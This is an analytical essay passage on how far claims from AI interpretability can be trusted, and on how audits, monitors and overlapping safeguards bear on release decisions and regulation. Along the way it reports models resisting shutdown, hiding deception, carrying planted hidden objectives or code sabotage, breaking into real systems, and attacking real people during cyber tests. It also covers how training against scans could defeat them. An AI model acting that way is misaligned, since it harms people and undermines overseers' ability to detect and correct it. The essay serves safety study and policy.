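Three weeks after Amodei's essay, Dan Hendrycks and Hiscott argued in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that the field deserved less money and attention. Their premise was that AI models are complex systems, like the weather. Meteorologists don't forecast by following individual molecules, and Hendrycks and Hiscott doubted that anyone would understand a model by starting from its neurons.

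They also argued that an explanation small enough for a person to hold in mind must leave something out. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while such an explanation might take up less than a kilobyte, about a billion times less. So much compression probably loses the unusual cases first, and safety problems often arise in those cases. This is a good argument against expecting a short explanation of a whole model. It is weaker against explanations of one behaviour, which can leave out most of the model, just as a mechanic can explain why a car won't start without describing every part.

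Their other evidence was the field's track record. In a 2021 study of BERT, researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron, but in a different set of texts, the neuron responded most to other kinds of sentence. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, used for a single task. Those components became less effective when the task's format changed slightly, so other parts of the model must have been involved too.

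Hendrycks and Hiscott concluded that the returns from interpretability had been "roughly nonexistent". One of their examples, DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoders on harmful requests, doesn't quite support this. The simple baseline that outperformed the autoencoders was a probe, which also uses the model's internal activity. The result is evidence against dividing that activity into labelled features, but looking inside the model still worked.

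Hendrycks and Hiscott wanted researchers to keep using model internals, but through representation engineering, which works with patterns across many neurons and steers a model by strengthening or weakening them. Hendrycks had helped develop this approach, so he was not a neutral judge. The approach also has the problem of labels. In AuditBench, steering with a pattern for honesty made models confess to misbehaviour they had not been trained to show.

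People who doubt interpretability can still support regulation. Hendrycks, for example, had helped write SB 1047, the California AI safety bill that Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against in 2024. If legislators think nobody will understand AI models soon, they have, if anything, more reason to want other safeguards.

### Potts and Nanda on what to rely on now

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) defended the field against the claim that its goal is impossible. He argued that neural networks are closed systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists haven't given up on understanding. He also listed cases where studying a network's insides had led to better models. In 2013, for instance, two researchers designed a record-setting image classifier using a new method of attributing decisions to parts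 of an image.

Potts conceded in writing that he had no success story on safety to point to. In 2025, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely flattering towards its users. People noticed this from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody identified a responsible circuit or got a warning from the model's internals.

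Potts then asked what he would do if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risk. He would hire large, varied teams of people and AIs to try to make it misbehave, and base his assessment on what they found. He would also invest seriously in interpretability for the long term, because he expected behavioural tests to start failing as the stakes rose. Both sides often confuse whether to fund interpretability research with whether to rely on it. Potts's answer separates the two, since a government can have good reason to fund the research but no reason yet to trust a safety case that depends on it.

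Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's interpretability team, had reached a similar position. In July 2025 he told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that he had moved from seeing the field as a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". He had once hoped to reverse-engineer models completely. Now he thought that finding deceptive AI "mediumly reliably" would be very useful, and that nobody should expect certainty from interpretability or any other safety research. One reason, which Wiblin raised in a question, was that even if researchers understood 90 percent of what a model was doing, the deception could be in the other 10 percent.

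Nanda therefore wanted a portfolio of safeguards. A second safeguard helps only to the extent that it catches dangerous models the first one misses. Suppose behavioural tests miss 30 percent of dangerous models and an internal monitor also misses 30 percent. If their misses are independent, only 9 percent of dangerous models get past both. If they miss the same models, 30 percent still get through, and the monitor has made the developer more confident without making the system safer. A regulator would need to know how much the misses overlap, which can't be worked out from two separate accuracy figures.

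He also described a case in which simpler methods were enough. Other researchers had reported that models sometimes interfered with attempts to shut them down, and Nanda wanted to know whether this was a survival instinct. His team read the model's written reasoning and found that it was trying to finish its assigned maths problems. When they told the model that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing, the resistance disappeared. Nanda wanted his team to tell decision makers when a demonstration wasn't frightening, so that they would believe the team when one was. Similarly, a false report that the black box problem is solved could make later, better-founded reports of progress harder to believe.

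### What laws and plans ask for

Government documents have generally treated interpretability as unfinished research. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 accepts that developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, and presents this as an obstacle to using AI in defence and other settings where lives are at stake. It recommends a research programme on interpretability, control and robustness, led by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. This view is almost the opposite of the one in the letter to Biden, though both documents aimed to speed up American AI. The plan funds the research but sets no safety test that a developer could pass by pointing to a model's internals.

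The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation. Providers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them using methods that reflect the state of the art, and must carry out and document adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. They must do this testing whatever they have found inside the model, so evidence from the model's internals can't be sufficient by itself. That evidence could still support an evaluation, and the "state of the art" might come to include interpretability tools if they became reliable enough.

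California came closest to meeting Amodei's first request in September 2025, when it passed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A developer that relies on interpretability can say so in what it publishes, but the law doesn't require developers to use interpretability methods.

None of the three main proposals on advanced AI in Congress had become law by early December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Their effect would depend heavily on what evidence the regulator accepted in those evaluations. One proposal, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. With enough access and expertise, they could check a developer's claims about its model's internals,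 which the Lords committee could not practically do in 2023.

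## What the cases share and how overconfidence changes decisions

A government evaluator working inside an AI company would need to know how claims about a model's internals tend to go wrong, and what a wrong one could cost. The two cases from brain science and the six from AI compare as follows:

| Case | What researchers measured | What people said | Missing comparison | Who corrected it, and how soon | Decision it touched |
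|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swing voters' brains (2007) | Blood oxygen in 20 people | Active amygdalas indicated anxiety | How often the amygdala is active in other mental states | 17 neuroscientists, in three days | None known, though a US court refused similar evidence in 2010 |
| Uncorrected brain maps | Voxels that passed a lenient threshold | These regions respond to the task | A correction for thousands of tests | Bennett and colleagues in 2009, after years of common use | None known |
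| Facts in GPT-2 XL (2022) | Whether restored activity brings back an answer | Middle layers store facts | Whether edits work best where each trace points | Hase and colleagues, the next year | None known |
| Autoencoder features (2023) | How well labels predict activity | The features reflect what the model learned | Label scores for an untrained network | Heap and colleagues, two years later | None known |
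| Cammarata's neurons (2026) | Neuron poles with one main job in one model | 99 percent of AI's neurons are clear | The same count in other models | Cammarata and other researchers, within days | Possibly OpenAI's talks with Goodfire |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | Labelled features active during cover-ups | Early versions "were aware their actions were deceptive" | How often the features are active in harmless sessions | No correction known | Little influence on the risk rating |
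| Audits of planted problems (2025) | Three of four teams found one hidden objective | Auditors can find hidden objectives | Audits without internal tools, and audits of sound models | Sheshadri and colleagues, within a year, on the tools only | Audits before release |
| Letter to President Biden (2023) | Probably features in a one-layer model | Researchers had "resolved" the black box problem | Any model of commercial size | Interpretability researchers, within about three months | Aimed at US and UK policy, with no visible effect |

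Five of the eight cases lacked a good estimate of how often the same result would turn up if the claim were false. The neuron headline and the letter to Biden instead applied a result from one network to AI in general.

Most of the overclaims developed in a similar way. Researchers found activity that correlated with a behaviour, or that changed the behaviour when they intervened on it. Someone named the activity after the behaviour, and readers mistook the name for the finding. People who repeated the claim then left out its qualifications, such as the name of the model or the word "preliminary".

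Some cases don't fit. The claim that early versions of Mythos Preview were aware of their deception began in Anthropic's own system card, not in the press. Anthropic's researchers ran a random-weights control on autoencoders two years before their critics did. ROME still edits facts even though tracing poorly predicts where it works, so a technique can keep working after the explanation behind it fails. Corrections can also overclaim, as *Cluster failure* did with its figure of 40,000 studies.

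The 2008 murder conviction in Pune is the clearest example of a decision-maker relying on an overclaimed inference, though the judge also had other evidence. None of the AI cases involves a developer releasing a model because of a mistaken label. An invented example makes it easier to see how overconfidence could affect a release decision.

### A release decision with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are made up. Based on earlier models, a developer estimates a 1 percent chance that its new model has a serious hidden problem. Its policy is to release a model only if that chance is below 0.3 percent. The developer scans the model's internals and finds nothing, using a tool with 95 percent specificity, meaning it clears 95 of every 100 models without such a problem.

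Whether the developer should go ahead depends on the scan's sensitivity, $s$, which is the share of real problems it catches. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{problem}\mid\text{clean scan})=\frac{0.01\,(1-s)}{0.01\,(1-s)+0.99\times 0.95}$$

Imagine 100,000 models like this one, 1,000 of which have a problem:

| | Scan catches 90% of problems | Scan catches 50% of problems |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty models that pass | 100 | 500 |
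| Sound models that pass | 94,050 | 94,050 |
| Chance that a model that passes is faulty | 0.11% | 0.53% |
| Below the 0.3% limit? | Yes | No |

The developer sees the same clean result in both columns, but it justifies a release in only one. To meet the limit, the scan has to catch at least 72 percent of problems. Lowering specificity to 80 percent raises the chance of a problem after a clean result from the better scan only from 0.11 to 0.13 percent. The prior matters a lot, because if it were 3 percent instead of 1, the chance of a problem would be 0.32 percent even with the better scan, and that exceeds the limit.

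A developer could easily believe the scan's sensitivity is 90 percent when it is 50. Suppose half of all hidden problems show up in most conversations and the other half only in rare circumstances, and the scan catches 90 percent of the first kind and 10 percent of the second. Its overall sensitivity is 50 percent, but a developer who had tested it only on the first kind would report 90. In its risk update on Mythos Preview, Anthropic similarly considers its audits better evidence against broad misalignment than against misbehaviour that occurs only under narrow conditions, for which it relies more on monitoring real use.

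The same update includes some evidence about the sensitivity of Anthropic's auditing methods, from four exercises that tested whether they could find planted problems. In the first, the hidden-objective game, human investigators found the planted problem. An automated audit spotted 7 of 10 odd behaviours that researchers had prompted Claude Sonnet 3.5 to show, and rated all four subtly misaligned versions of Claude Sonnet 4 as worse than ordinary ones. In the latest exercise, the audit missed a model that put bugs into code only after working in several sessions with the same memory file.

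That makes 12 successes in 16. The test models differ too much to average properly, but even if they didn't, this result would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 48 to 93 percent. In the invented example, that range would leave between 0.08 and 0.55 percent after a clean audit, so the developer couldn't tell from this evidence whether it had met its own limit.

### Two scans that miss the same problems

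Suppose the developer runs two scans, each with 90 percent sensitivity, and both come back clean. If their errors are independent, ten of the 1,000 faulty models pass both, and the chance of a problem falls to 0.01 percent. If the second scan always gives the same result as the first, the chance is still 0.11 percent, and a developer who assumed independence would underestimate it by a factor of about ten.

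A worse scan that misses different problems would be more useful than a duplicate of the first. If it caught only half of all problems, including half of those the first missed, two clean results would leave about a 0.06 percent chance of a problem.

Scans can overlap because two tools read the same layer or because two teams tuned their tools on the same planted problems. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) found that behavioural tests overlap too, in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Google DeepMind's safety case argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals of its own. The reviewers judged the tests of stealth less independent than their number suggested. They also chose not to publish numerical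 estimates of how strong the evidence was, partly because so much of it overlapped.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that people could combine even correct research into an overconfident safety assessment. For example, multiplying two tools' accurate miss rates underestimates the chance that both miss a problem if they tend to miss the same ones. Researchers can measure this overlap by running both tools on the same planted problems and counting how many both miss.

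### Dropping other safeguards after a clean scan

Now give the developer a monitor that watches the model in use and stops four out of five hidden problems before they do serious harm. It is expensive, and after a clean scan somebody proposes switching it off. Assume that every problem does harm unless the monitor stops it, and that the monitor's failures have nothing to do with the scan's. The chance of serious harm is then:

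| Safeguards | Scan catches 90% | Scan catches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor, no scan | 0.20% | 0.20% |
| Clean scan, no monitor | 0.11% | 0.53% |
| Clean scan and monitor | 0.02% | 0.11% |

Replacing the monitor with the scan nearly halves the risk if the scan is as good as the developer thinks, but more than doubles it if the scan catches only half of all problems. Keeping both is much safer in either case.

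Something like this happened in Anthropic's latest exercise, where monitoring detected the harmful behaviour that the audit had missed. A developer that had relied on the audit and switched off the monitoring would have had no warning of it.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) also argues for several layers of protection when a failure could be catastrophic, including system designs that make harm less likely and strong, independent defences. It points out that engineers need much more evidence to establish aviation-level reliability than everyday reliability. A scan tested on a handful of planted problems provides far less evidence than the aviation level requires.

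### Accepting an audit

An audit can be accurate without supporting the decision based on it. Barrett and colleagues found that DeepMind's tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini did not reliably show the tested abilities, but only weakly supported the broader claim that it lacked dangerous abilities in real use. The same problem arises when a researcher infers a function from a label, although these tests measured behaviour rather than the model's internals.

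The reviewers also challenged DeepMind's premise that an AI would have to be as stealthy as the most skilled people to do severe harm. A faulty software update needed no stealth to lose the trading firm Knight Capital over $460 million in 2012, when it sent more than four million orders into the market in 45 minutes. In fairness to DeepMind, the reviewers couldn't tell whether it had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had published it only as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard.

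An outside reviewer's access limits what they can check. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, using only Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. Someone with only a report can check whether its argument is consistent, but not whether its feature labels are correct. METR expects the terms of future reviews to be different.

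Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports wider doubts about the science behind safety evaluations and the independence of the people who run them. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people talk of "auditing" and "verifying" before the science can support it. Companies don't usually make standardized claims about risk that an auditor could prove or disprove, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control.

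Auditors also need to know what a search covered. By July 30, 2026, Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests, and had found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth. The company then ran a coarse filter over 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million (about 2 percent) that the filter flagged. This second search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Finding the known incidents again was a useful check, though unknown ones may be harder to find. Anthropic was searching text, but a scan for features would also miss anything outside the sessions it covered.

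Even a correct reading of a model's internals may not tell an auditor how far to trust a test. In Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, an AI investigator examined the model's internals, and an AI judge scored whether awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice. The judge's answer was yes in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gives almost no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. The audit would still be informative if the awareness made the model slightly more polite, but close to worthless if it made the model hide sabotage. The judge's score is an interpretation of the readings, so to test it researchers would have to suppress the awareness and see whether the model's choices changed.

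### Writing a rule around one method

Suppose a law required all developers to pass a feature scan but let them choose how to set it up. Autoencoder features change with the set-up, so a developer could try several set-ups and submit the best result.

If the better scan in the invented example were run in five set-ups with independent errors, at least one would miss the problem in a faulty model 41 percent of the time ($1-0.9^5$). After such a "clean" result, the chance of a problem would be 0.41 percent, which is over the limit even though each set-up catches 90 percent of problems. Semrau's lawyer tried something similar by presenting a passed brain scan after a failed one.

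A better rule would require evidence about whichever method developers use. They would report how many planted problems the method caught, how often it flagged sound models, how many attempts they made, and whether they had trained the model on the method's results. American courts already do this with scientific testimony when they ask for a method's error rate. The rule would also let developers switch to better tools without waiting for a new law.

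The planted problems would have to be varied. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing auditing tools on models trained in many ways, because nobody knows which of these models most resemble future ones. They also found that the raw output of internal tools was too long and noisy for their AI auditor to use, so they had to develop several stages of filtering. A law that specified "a sparse autoencoder" would leave out this filtering, which could greatly affect what an auditor finds.

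*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) suggests that policymakers and auditors need summaries of a whole system. That is realistic, since few of them will read feature lists, but the summaries also need to include error rates. The disclosure rule that Lin and Liu proposed for research papers would help whoever writes them.

### False alarms and too much distrust

In the invented example, the better scan flags 900 of the 1,000 faulty models and 4,950 of the 99,000 sound ones:

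$$P(\text{problem}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{900}{900+4{,}950}\approx 15\%$$

A company that abandoned every flagged model would abandon more than five sound ones for each faulty one. But ignoring the flag would also be a mistake, because a flagged model has a 15 percent chance of being faulty, about 50 times the developer's limit. The sensible response is to run a different test. If that test is as accurate as the scan, its errors are unrelated to the scan's, and it also flags the model, the chance that the model is faulty rises to about 77 percent.

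How many false alarms are acceptable depends on their consequences. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says that the company made Fable 5's safeguards deliberately cautious. They trigger in less than 5 percent of sessions on average, sometimes on harmless requests. The user then gets an answer from a weaker model, which is an annoyance. In September, Anthropic also chose a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was better at hacking, and accepted that this would block some harmless uses. A similar rate of false alarms would be much more disruptive in a scan that could stop a release.

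Distrusting every internal tool would also discard useful information. Even the weak scan in the example nearly halves the chance of a hidden problem, from 1 to 0.53 percent. Some uses need only a reliable signal, not a claim about what part of a model does. For example, *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* describes systems that use a model's internal activity to predict when its answer is wrong, so that software can pass the question to another method.

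People may also dismiss bad behaviour because of what they think the model believed. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to its task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the model in simulated copies of the test. It often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that doing so would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment, even when it could be explained by the model believing it was in a simulation.

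### Where the comparison with brains fails

Järviniemi and colleagues put identical copies of their subject into the same situation over and over, which no neuroscientist could do. AI researchers can also record every number inside a model and change one of them exactly. They can compare a trained network with an untrained copy, while an adult human brain has no untrained copy to compare it with. So AI researchers have less excuse than neuroscientists for leaving out a comparison.

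Perfect access to a network still doesn't guarantee an explanation. The Transmitter's *Trading places*, an essay on what neuroscience and machine learning have borrowed from each other, points out that in the worst case, the number of interventions needed to understand a network fully grows exponentially with the number of neurons. A network of 20 neurons has about a million subsets that a researcher could silence, and a network of 300 has more subsets than there are atoms in the observable universe.

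The essay also argues that neuroscientists should worry about the localization errors AI researchers have found, because neuroscientists also infer what neurons do by stimulating or silencing them. AI researchers could discover these errors because they can check a network thoroughly, but the same mistake in a brain might go unnoticed.

Models also change faster than brains. What neuroscientists wrote about the amygdala in 2007 still applies to voters today. Anthropic went from Mythos Preview in April 2026 to Mythos 5 in June, 5.1 in September and 5.2 in November. The correction on stored facts took one year, and the correction on autoencoder features took two. At that rate, a claim about one model would be corrected only after several newer models had come out, too late to affect the first model's release.

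Broader findings may last longer than findings about individual features or components. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that separately trained autoencoders can learn different features that cover the same larger region of activity. They also cite cases in which a model's algorithm stayed much the same during training although the components carrying it out changed. A claim about the algorithm might survive an update that makes a claim about one component false.

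A developer can adjust a model millions of times against the scan meant to detect its problems. Brain scanning has this weakness only in a mild form, since a suspect can practise for a lie detector. If training against a model scan lowered its sensitivity from 90 to 50 percent, a developer who still used the old figure would report a 0.11 percent chance of a problem after a clean scan, when the true chance was 0.53 percent. Even fixing training problems that features reveal, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, could favour problems the features don't detect if a developer did it many times.

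Companies that sell AI models do much of the research on what happens inside them. Neuroscience has had a similar conflict of interest, since Cephos sold the scans that Semrau wanted to use in court. A neuroscientist who doubted the swing-voter article could scan other volunteers, but an outsider who doubts a feature label in Mythos Preview can't examine the feature unless Anthropic allows it. Barrett and colleagues want developers to give trusted reviewers controlled access to evidence the developers can't publish, with more access for higher-stakes decisions.
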